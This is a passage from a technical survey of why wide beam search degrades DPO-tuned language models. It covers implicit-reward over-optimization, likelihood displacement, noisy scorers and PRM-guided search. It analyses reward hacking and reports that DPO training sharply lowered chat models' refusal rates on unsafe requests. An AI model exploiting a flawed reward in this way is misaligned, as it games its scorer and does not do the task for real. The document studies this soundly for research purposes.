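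In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used small proxy reward models to choose among thousands of answers that a 1.4-billion-parameter model had generated for each prompt. A larger reward model supplied the true scores. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as $n$ increased. Khalaf and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the true reward from best-of-$n$ can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as $n$ increases.

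An imperfect reward is not enough to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-$n$ does no harm. DPO's implicit reward has an unknown constant for each prompt, which is harmless for the same reason.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-$n$. So if quality falls as $n$ grows, the reward must be ranking some answers wrongly.

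This inference fails for beam search, because likelihood search ranks answers by the implicit reward plus a reference term, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A wider beam can raise this total by finding text that is more likely under the reference model, even if its reward is lower. This happened in the worked tree, where the reward was exact. The examples by Rohatgi and colleagues showed that pruning can also discard the best answers even when the values are exact.

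The reference term should also restrain reward hacking, since an answer that earns a high reward by being strange has a low reference probability. The results of Berdoz and colleagues fit this. When they searched on the log ratio alone, quality dropped quickly with wider beams, but it hardly changed when they searched on plain likelihood. This suggests that a search can exploit an implicit reward, but that the reference term partly keeps ordinary beam search from doing so.

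This protection is limited. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Khalaf and colleagues cite a proof that a KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. As the copying example shows, the reference term also offers almost no protection against text that is both bad and predictable.

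We also can't place beam widths on Gao and colleagues' curves. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, and they list beam search among the methods still to be studied. Their best-of-$n$ data end at a KL divergence of about 10, well below the roughly 27 for a search that always returns the same 30-token summary. A wider beam may reduce the divergence by finding more predictable text, in which case Khalaf and colleagues' definition of hacking wouldn't apply.

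### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to show the implicit reward of DPO summaries rising while their quality falls as the beam widens. Measuring the implicit reward would take little compute, because the reference model needs only one pass over each finished summary. The reward includes an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels when summaries of the same posts are compared at every width.

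Suppose that widening the beam from 5 to 50 raises the average log-probability of the summaries from −20 to −18, and that people like them less. With $\beta = 0.1$, two very different things could have happened:

| Invented example | $\log \pi$ | $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 beams | −20 | −30 | 1.0 |
| 50 beams, if the search exploits the reward | −18 | −45 | 2.7 |
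| 50 beams, if it finds predictable text | −18 | −20 | 0.2 |

The middle row would be evidence of over-optimization, although picking the highest of many noisy scores could also contribute to the increase in implicit reward. In the last row, the implicit reward falls along with quality. The reward would then correctly score the worse summaries lower, and the search would have chosen them despite their lower scores.

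Gao and colleagues' design would make the test stronger. A large reward model could label the pairs for DPO and then score the summaries from every beam width. This would avoid GPT-4's preference for length and allow thousands of prompts instead of 256. Running the test at several values of $\beta$ would add another check. If the search is exploiting the reward, the decline should start at narrower beams when $\beta$ is small, because the reference term has less weight.

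Summaries that run to the length limit should be counted separately. In the syringe example, the text before "A:" is a reasonable summary. If cutting off the copied text restored most of the win rate, the main problem at wide beams would be that the model fails to stop.

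## Does wide search leave the data the reward was learned from?

People's comparisons determine the implicit reward only for answers like the ones they compared. For other answers, the reward depends on how the network generalizes, and a wide beam may find some whose reward is too high. A learned bias, such as a bonus for length, is a different problem because it misleads the search even among ordinary summaries.

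Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues describe both as explanations of over-optimization in RLHF. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes during training, so its errors show up as training proceeds. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never scores the model's own answers, so errors on unfamiliar answers can stay hidden until decoding.

### Why preferred answers become less probable

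DPO usually lowers the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, the identity in the section on token scores shows that the average log ratio of those answers is about minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the training data "in favor of extrapolated responses", and they warn that this could cause overfitting.

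The fall can occur even when the reward has no error. In the worked tree, where the reward is exact, the average log ratio of the reference model's answers is −0.09, and the two answers that gain probability are the two with the highest rewards.

The identity also covers everything the reference model might write, and the preferred answers in the training set are a tiny sample of that. A network could raise the probability of every one of them and still satisfy the identity, so whether their probabilities fall is an empirical question. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which studies this kind of fall and proposes a remedy, measured likelihoods on held-out test data and found that they dropped sharply for both preferred and rejected answers.

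Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared the fall in the probability of held-out preferred answers with the quality of the Reddit summaries. As the probability fell, the win rate first rose and then declined, so only a large fall accompanied a loss of quality.

Each compared answer has almost no probability. A 30-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.4 has a total probability of about one in a trillion, so lowering it to zero frees almost no probability for other summaries. But the network computes the probabilities of all summaries with the same parameters, so changing one summary's probability also changes those of many similar summaries.

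### What the comparisons leave open

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, one for each answer in a pair. If a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.01, and further training cuts these to 0.002 and 0.001, the difference stays the same, and so does the loss. The 0.027 of probability that the two answers lost can go to any other answers.

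Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues state this more generally. They write the comparisons as a matrix $Q$ with one row per comparison and one column for every possible pair of prompt and answer. Each row has $+1$ in the column of the preferred answer, $-1$ in that of the other, and 0 elsewhere. If the vector $\ell$ lists the log ratios of all possible answers, the loss is

$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top \ell\big)$$

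where $q_i$ is row $i$ and $g$ is the loss function for one pair. Adding any vector $u$ with $Qu = 0$ leaves the loss unchanged. There are many such vectors, since the Reddit data supply at most 64,832 rows while the number of possible answers is astronomically large. The researchers adapt a proof that, under two conditions, infinitely many of the loss's minima put probability on answers outside the data. The data must leave some freedom among the compared answers, and every prompt must have at least one answer that nobody compared.

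Their smallest example has three answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and two contradictory comparisons. $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in one and loses to it in the other. If the reference model gives the answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability. A model that splits its probability evenly between those two reaches the minimum, and so, in the limit, does one that always writes $y_3$.

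The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. To test whether it does, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a tree with three choices at each step, using a single comparison between two paths. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred path, as developers do with language models. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both compared paths became less probable during training, and some paths outside the data gained substantial probability.

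### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answers' probability. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They studied it in the simplest setting they could find, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to reply with a single token that agreed or disagreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

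| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None among the main gainers |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as a lowercase "yes". The damage occurred when the two tokens had similar meanings.

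This is surprising, because the loss alone gives no reason for a token that always wins to become less probable. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a rule for a single training step: an answer becomes more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance that the current model implies. An answer that always wins should then always gain. A direct calculation agrees. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a step would add some amount $\delta$ to the preferred answer's score and subtract $\delta$ from the other's. After normalization, the log-probability of the preferred answer would change by

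$$\delta\,\big(1 - \pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

which is never negative. The fall must come from the parameters that answers share.

A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the network's hidden state with a vector for that token, called its unembedding. Razin and colleagues show that DPO pushes the hidden state toward the unembedding of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction largely cancels the meaning of refusal that the two words share. The hidden state then moves toward whatever distinguishes them, which raises the score of any token whose unembedding points in that direction, including "Yes".

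For longer answers, their theory gives a measure of similarity between the two answers in a pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over all positions in the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. On UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers, training on pairs with higher scores always lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, and training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop in probability.

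Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. If the same holds for summaries, the pairs in which people chose the shorter summary would be the least effective at making such summaries more likely. Nobody has checked this on the Reddit data.

Displacement also caused harm in a realistic task. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that the models had written. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

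Two summaries of the same Reddit post resemble each other much as two refusals do, so the summarization models may also have undergone displacement. But DPO generally improves summaries, which suggests that most of that displacement was harmless. The researchers say it is hard to characterize in general which answers gain probability.

### Rewards without a limit

Preference datasets usually contain a single judgment per pair. If people would choose one summary over another 73% of the time, the true difference in reward is 1, but a single recorded choice gives an observed rate of 100%. The loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ then keeps falling as the margin $z$ grows, from 0.13 at $z = 2$ to 0.007 at $z = 5$ and 0.00005 at $z = 10$, and has no minimum at any finite value. With ten judgments that split 7 to 3, the minimum would be at $z = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$.

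Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when every answer occurs in only one pair, the optimal models include some that put nearly all their probability on answers nobody compared. For every $\beta$ above zero, the best possible loss requires an infinite margin between the two answers in a pair, so $\beta$ can slow the drift but doesn't change where it ends. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a margin of 5 multiplies the preferred answer's probability relative to the other by $e^{50}$.

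They also worked out where the probability goes in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one probability regardless of context. Suppose the vocabulary has only the words "nervous", "about", "first", "beach" and "date", and people prefer "nervous about beach date" to "nervous about first date". The two texts differ only in "beach" and "first", so training raises the score of "beach" by some amount $\tau$, lowers that of "first" by the same amount, and leaves the rest alone. The probabilities of three texts are then:

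| Text | Before training | At $\tau = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| nervous about beach date (preferred) | 0.0016 | 0.00007 |
| nervous about first date (rejected) | 0.0016 | 0.0000002 |
| beach beach beach beach | 0.0016 | 0.57 |

The preferred text is now about 400 times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss is almost zero at $\beta = 1$. But both have become much less probable, and most of the probability has gone to "beach beach beach beach", a text that no one rated. Any likelihood search, including greedy decoding, returns that text.

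A real language model takes context into account, and training stops long before the margins become infinite, so the damage is much smaller than in the example. But the example shows why search is more exposed than sampling. Sampling returns each bad answer only in proportion to its probability, while search looks for the most probable answer. Search compares final log-probabilities, so the answer that gained the most can still lose. An answer whose log-probability rises from −30 to −18 beats one that stays at −20, but one that rises from −60 to −30 loses to both.

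Fisch and colleagues propose training the language model to match the scores of a separate reward model. For two answers to the same prompt, the loss is the squared difference between the reward model's margin and the implicit one:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\,(\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2))\big)^2$$

Because the target is finite, training does not push the implicit reward to grow without limit. The benefit was small on ordinary dialogue data. A version that used several reward models beat DPO in 49.7% of direct comparisons and lost in 46.9%.

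### How well the implicit reward handles unfamiliar answers

The separate reward model in RLHF, called an explicit reward model, also has to generalize, so it is a natural comparison for the implicit reward. It passes the network's hidden state for the whole answer through a single layer that outputs one number. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer first.

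On held-out data from the training source, the two were about equal, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources it was ahead in more than 90%. The gap was largest for models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data:

| Model | Implicit, same source | Explicit, same source | Implicit, other sources | Explicit, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
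| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

Both kinds of reward got worse on unfamiliar data, and the implicit one fell further. With the other two training sets, it trailed the explicit one by 1 to 4 points on data from other sources. But the implicit reward sometimes did better. When Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, its implicit reward averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of harder tests, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model.

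Lin and colleagues also tested the effects of new prompts and new answers separately. They tested rewards trained on Reddit summaries on summaries of news articles, and rewards trained on UltraFeedback on answers that Llama 3 models wrote to the same kinds of prompts. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. The second test is closer to beam search, because a wider beam changes the summary but not the post.

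The follow-up paper *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* attributes the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. Raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that could appear in the same place, so a paraphrase of a preferred answer can lose reward. The explicit model's score depends on the hidden state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. In a test, the researchers trained models to prefer agreement with a statement, using four handwritten answers that agreed and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked those answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases.

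In more natural conditions the gap was smaller, and in one case it went the other way. These are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward is therefore weak on only some unfamiliar data, where the wording changes but the subject stays the same. A beam search over summaries of one post makes that kind of change. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found a tie, but the follow-up found a gap of more than 10 points. If the follow-up is right, the implicit reward also makes many errors on ordinary answers.

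The implicit reward's greater flexibility may be part of the cause. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that the implicit reward's final layer has one weight for every combination of vocabulary entry and hidden dimension. With 50,000 entries and 2,560 dimensions, that is 128 million weights, compared with 2,560 for the explicit model. When trained on random preference labels, the implicit reward learned them almost perfectly and its loss on other data rose, while the explicit model's loss stayed near that of random guessing. A reward that can memorize noise can also give large scores to accidental features of a few summaries.

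None of these studies tested answers that a search had selected for their high scores. The accuracy gaps of a few points were measured on typical pairs, but a wide beam's results depend on the most overrated answers it can reach.

### Telling the two kinds of error apart

The length bias from the previous section shows how a learned bias can mix with errors on unfamiliar answers. The bias barely shows in the rewards for the compared answers but is strong in the rewards for the model's own answers, which are much longer. The reward therefore probably doesn't contain a length bonus that is equally strong for all answers.

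The previous section proposed measuring log ratios and reference-model probabilities at each beam width. Those measurements, together with summary length, would also help separate these two explanations.

| As the beam widens | Learned length bias | Error on unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Changes in the direction that the training pairs favored | May change in either direction |
| Log ratio | Rises by a steady amount per extra token | Rises by much more than length predicts |
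| Reference probability | Stays high for the extra tokens | Drops sharply for at least some tokens |

Suppose the average summary grows from 35 to 71 tokens at $\beta = 0.1$. The length bonus estimated in the previous section would raise the log ratio by 5.4. If the measured rise were 20, most of it would have to come from something else, such as errors on unfamiliar answers or the search picking, from many candidates, those whose scores are high by chance.

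An answer's probability under the reference model doesn't measure how closely the answer resembles the compared ones. For example, the copied post from the previous section is unlike anything in the comparison data but easy to predict. Its one improbable step is the start of the copying, which an average over the answer would hide, so the test should record the probability of each token.

A second experiment could vary the length bias in the training data directly. Fisch and colleagues have already built suitable data from the Reddit comparisons. They relabeled all the pairs with a reward model, which they also used to judge quality, and drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary's win rate ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. They found that matching a separate reward model beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, but they sampled their summaries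 instead of using beam search.

Running beam search on DPO models trained on these sets would test whether wide beams lengthen summaries because of a learned length bias. If so, they should lengthen summaries when longer ones usually won in the training data and shorten them when shorter ones usually won. If the summaries grow at every setting, the bias in the data is not the main cause.

Ranking sampled summaries would be a check that takes less computation. Samples vary in length, so a learned length bias would still affect the choice among them, but few would be as strange as the text a wide beam can find. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that V-STaR is protected from such text because its DPO model only ranks finished solutions.

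The most direct test would be to have people compare wide-beam summaries with ordinary summaries of the same posts, then retrain the model on the old and new pairs together. If the reward was wrong only because nobody had rated such text, the new comparisons should correct it, and quality should start to decline at a wider beam than before. If the raters favor length too much, the new labels would repeat that bias and the summaries would keep getting longer.

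## How do small scoring errors grow as more candidates are compared?

A wide search can choose badly even when the reward's errors are random and average out to zero. It returns the candidate with the highest score, which can come from high quality or from a lucky error. The more candidates the search compares, the larger the luckiest error is likely to be. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this effect in 1993 for reinforcement learning programs that pick the action with the highest estimated value. Khalaf and colleagues call it the winner's curse.

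### The best of many noisy scores

Dalal and colleagues derived a limit on useful beam width from this effect. In their model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. One of the $n$ candidates is good, and the other $n-1$ are equally poor, with quality lower by $\Delta$.

The good candidate's score equals its quality on average, because it is a single draw. But it has to beat the best of the $n-1$ poor scores, which on average exceeds the poor candidates' quality by about

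$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

When this bonus is as large as $\Delta$, the best poor candidate scores as high as the good one on average. Solving for $n$ gives the limit

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ appears squared in an exponent, so improving the scorer matters far more than widening the search. For example, halving the noise to raise the ratio from 1.5 to 3 increases the limit from about 4 candidates to 91. Dalal and colleagues generate $k$ continuations for each of $k$ partial answers, so a beam of width $k$ compares $k^2$ candidates. A width of 4 gives 16 candidates, which requires a ratio of at least 2.3.

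They argue that the limit is conservative for two reasons. It counts a failure whenever any poor candidate outscores the good one, although a beam of $k$ drops the good candidate only if at least $k$ poor ones do. It also assumes there is only one good candidate, and having several makes it more likely that at least one survives.

A third reason is that the square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. For 15 poor candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the exact average is 1.74σ. The table compares the pool-size limits from the formula and from exact averages. The last two columns give the chance of finding the good candidate when the pool is as large as the formula's limit.

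| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Limit from the formula | Limit from exact averages | Good candidate has the top score | Random pick is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 71% | 13% |
| 3 | 91 | 440 | 69% | 1% |

At its supposed limit, the search still finds the good candidate about two times out of three. So the limit marks where the guarantee stops holding, and search can still be useful well beyond it.

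### Can random errors make quality fall?

In this model the chance of success falls as $n$ grows because every added candidate is poor. If the candidates are sampled from a language model, some of the added ones are good. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved that under best-of-$n$ sampling the expected quality of the chosen answer never falls as $n$ grows, as long as the scoring errors are normal, independent of quality and have the same variance for all answers. Under those conditions, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for the case in which quality is also normally distributed.

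The quality of the chosen answer can decline as more candidates are compared if the scoring errors are heavy-tailed or if they are larger for poor answers. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is nearly always the result of an extreme error, so the quality of the chosen answer drifts back to that of a random one. To illustrate the second case, suppose that half of all answers are good and score 1 point higher on average than the poor ones. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and either 1 or 2 for poor ones.

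| Candidates | Chosen answer is good, equal noise | Chosen answer is good, poor answers twice as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 4 | 74% | 58% |
| 16 | 86% | 40% |
| 100 | 94% | 11% |

In the last column, the scorer doesn't overrate poor answers on average, but their scores vary more, so most of the very high scores go to poor answers. Quality therefore rises slightly with a few candidates and then falls steeply, which resembles the curve that Rafailov and colleagues found for beam search. In the equal-noise column, where $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, the formula of Dalal and colleagues gives a limit of 3 candidates, but quality is still rising at 100.

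A scorer with high pairwise accuracy can still pick worse answers as it compares more candidates. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the scorer ranked 83% of answer pairs correctly, but quality still fell as the number of candidates $n$ grew.

Declines were uncommon in their tests of real reward models. They tested 13 models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With one of these reward models, correctness peaked at 2 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, correctness was highest with a single random answer, and picking among 32 lowered it by 8 to 17 points.

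Heavy tails also seem uncommon. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. But they suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality, in which case the proof for independent errors doesn't apply.

A wider beam keeps partial answers that a narrower beam would have discarded for their lower scores, whereas a larger sample adds new answers drawn at random. If the partial answers kept by the wider beam are worse on average, the assumption that most added candidates are poor may suit beam search better than it suits best-of-$n$.

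### The experiment with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested their account in the reasoning experiment described earlier, with three models and 5,975 questions on subjects such as math, medicine and logic. They searched over whole reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long, and used two scorers: the model's own perplexity and a process reward model (PRM), a separate model trained to estimate whether a step is correct. They tried only beam widths from 1 to 4 because a single run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on a GPU. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

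| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Change | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | +0.1 | 71.7 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | −5.4 | 59.2 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | −3.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

With the PRM, width 4 was best for all three models. Each gain is about two standard errors if the runs were independent. The two declines with perplexity are weaker evidence, at 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors.

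The experiment supports the general claim that a better scorer makes wider search worthwhile, but it doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ for either scorer. They inferred from the accuracies that the width limit is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM.

They also traced individual failures by the Mistral model on high school biology, where beam search with perplexity was right 59.7% of the time and a single sample 63.0%. In one question, the search compared 12 candidates at the second step and ranked a path to the wrong answer above a path to the right one, with scores of −3.0405 and −3.0496, a difference of only 0.009. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of the 2,770 such selections in this subject.

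On each of 25 questions that a single sample got right and the wide beam got wrong, the wide beam's answer had the better score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search for high scores should usually find higher ones, and the wide beam's answers may also have scored higher on the questions it got right. A small difference in score also does no harm if both candidates are equally good.

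Likelihood is not always too noisy for reasoning problems, either. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, included ordinary beam search on likelihood among their baselines, with much wider beams. On 500 competition math problems it improved both of their models:

| Model | Greedy decoding | 16 beams | 64 beams |
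|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 45.8% | 53.6% | 53.0% |

### Errors over many steps

A beam search selects candidates repeatedly and can't recover a good beginning it has discarded. Joo and Klabjan analyzed this with the same kind of normal noise. Adding candidates at a step makes it likelier that at least one can still lead to the right answer, but also that an unpromising one gets a high score by luck. A wider beam helps because more unpromising candidates must get lucky scores at once to push out every promising one. But the risk of losing every promising candidate grows with the number of steps. If that risk is 5% at each step, the search keeps at least one promising candidate through 10 steps 60% of the time, and through 20 steps only 36% of the time.

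One experiment added random errors to a PRM's scores while it guided a beam search on 100 math problems. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 did not lower accuracy. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 lowered it by about 13% of its original value, and those with a standard deviation of 3 lowered it by 17%.

Scores of partial answers also tend to be noisier than scores of complete ones. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), the correlation between the score from a process reward model (PRM) and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of math problems, beam search guided by this PRM was right 71.9% of the time, no better than the 72.7% from choosing among eight complete solutions. When the search kept only the best candidate at each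 step, comparing 20 candidates instead of 6 lowered accuracy slightly, from 71.6% to 71.2%. At least one of the eight complete solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the scorer sometimes failed to pick a correct solution that was available.

He and colleagues studied another source of noise, the estimation of next-token probabilities from a limited number of draws. Rare tokens that happen to be drawn can crowd the right token out of the beam. If the right token has a probability of 1 in 50 at every step, there are cases in which a search with 156 draws per step loses the best answer at least half the time at any width from 2 to 78. Ordinary beam search avoids this noise because it takes the probabilities directly from the model. In their analysis of a modified beam search, a wider beam reduces the risk of discarding the best answer but does not reduce the errors of the reward model used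 to make the final choice.

### Overestimated values in fine-tuned models

*Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to beam search over tokens. Dalal and colleagues cite it to support their account, but name the wrong authors.

Like Rafailov and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues treat a model's logits as a Q-function. If only complete answers earn a reward and the logits satisfy the Bellman equations, the total log-probability of a partial answer is the Q-value of its latest token minus the value of the prompt. Beam search therefore keeps the partial answers whose latest tokens have the highest Q-values.

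Supervised fine-tuning corrects these values only for the partial answers that occur in the demonstrations, so errors can remain elsewhere. Beam search compares many continuations and favors those whose values are too high, so it can end up in text that training barely covered. Greedy decoding is less affected, because an error changes its output only if it changes which token is most probable.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is an extra term in the fine-tuning loss:

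$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the average runs over states $s$ from the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 in the main experiments. The new term favors high values in those states. A model could raise the values without changing any probability by adding the same constant to all the logits in a state, but the gradient of the term pushes each logit up in proportion to the token's current probability. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the first token's logit gets more than twice the push. The model therefore becomes more confident in the text it already favors along the demonstrations.

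The researchers tested this on Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. The largest model, trained on about 10,300 worked solutions, had these accuracies:

| Test | Beam of 5, ordinary loss | Beam of 5, extra term | Greedy, ordinary loss | Greedy, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 54.7% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
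| MATH-500 (competition math) | 41.4% | 60.4% | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| Gaokao (Chinese college entrance exam, in English) | 28.6% | 51.4% | 51.9% | 49.1% |

The extra term raised the accuracy of beam search by 19 to 33 points, mostly because beam search had done so badly without it. Compared with greedy decoding of the ordinary model, the new method gained 0.6 and 4.4 points on the first two tests and lost 0.5 on the third. For the smallest model, beam search already worked reasonably well, and the extra term added only 0.3 to 3.4 points.

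These accuracies don't prove that inflated Q-values caused the collapse. The search compared total log-probabilities without length normalization, which favors short answers and could also have contributed.

### What carries over to DPO summaries

All of these experiments used tasks with right and wrong answers, and most searched over whole steps. By contrast, a summary can be partly good, and ordinary beam search works token by token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, five beams have 250,000 possible extensions, but nearly all are too improbable to compete. The $n$ in the formula of Dalal and colleagues therefore has no clear counterpart in ordinary beam search.

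Their assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for beam search. They justify it by noting that the model samples and scores each candidate separately. But candidates that share most of their text probably share most of their errors too, and a shared error doesn't affect the ranking. If any two candidates' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the bonus for the best of many is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

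No published study appears to have measured the noise of a DPO reward on summaries during beam search, but accuracy on preference pairs allows a rough guess. In the model with equal normal noise, a scorer ranks a good answer above a poor one with probability $\Phi\big(\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The implicit rewards that Lin and colleagues tested picked the preferred answer 71% to 82% of the time on data similar to their training data, which corresponds to a $\Delta/\sigma$ of about 0.8 to 1.3 and a limit of 2 or 3 candidates. These estimates are probably too low, because some of the scorer's apparent mistakes are errors in the human labels. The implicit rewards they trained on dialogue picked the preferred summary only 55% to 61% of the time.

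The noise in a DPO reward probably varies between answers. Zhao, Wang and Wu found that token scores fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain. Errors also add up over an answer. If they are independent from token to token, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the length, so a 71-token summary has about 1.4 times the noise of a 35-token one. Long summaries would then be overrepresented among the highest rewards even if the reward had no bias toward length. This could help explain why wider beams gave longer and worse summaries, although in likelihood search the reference model's log-probability also lowers the score with each extra token.

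Researchers could measure the effect of luck by splitting the Reddit comparisons in half, training a DPO model on each half, searching with the first model and scoring its summaries with both. Random errors peculiar to the first model would inflate only its scores, while a flaw both models share, such as a learned length bias, would inflate the scores from both. The effect of luck could be large, since the best of 50 equally good candidates with independent errors would score about 1.1σ higher on average than the best of 5.

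## Would wide beams fail without preference tuning, and why do answers grow longer?

Years before anyone tried beam search on DPO models, machine translation researchers found that quality rose as the beam widened, up to a point, and then fell. Their systems learned only from example translations, without rewards or preference pairs, so some of the decline in the Reddit summaries may come from likelihood search itself. But the translations got shorter as the beam widened, while the summaries got longer.

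### The decline in translation

Before neural networks, wider beams usually improved statistical translation systems, or at least did no harm. Koehn and Knowles (*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, 2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that BLEU fell beyond some beam width in almost every case. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. They attributed the fall mainly to shorter translations. Dividing scores by length raised the best result for five of the eight pairs and moved the best width to 30–50 in almost all of them, but quality still fell at larger widths. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named this pattern the "beam search curse".

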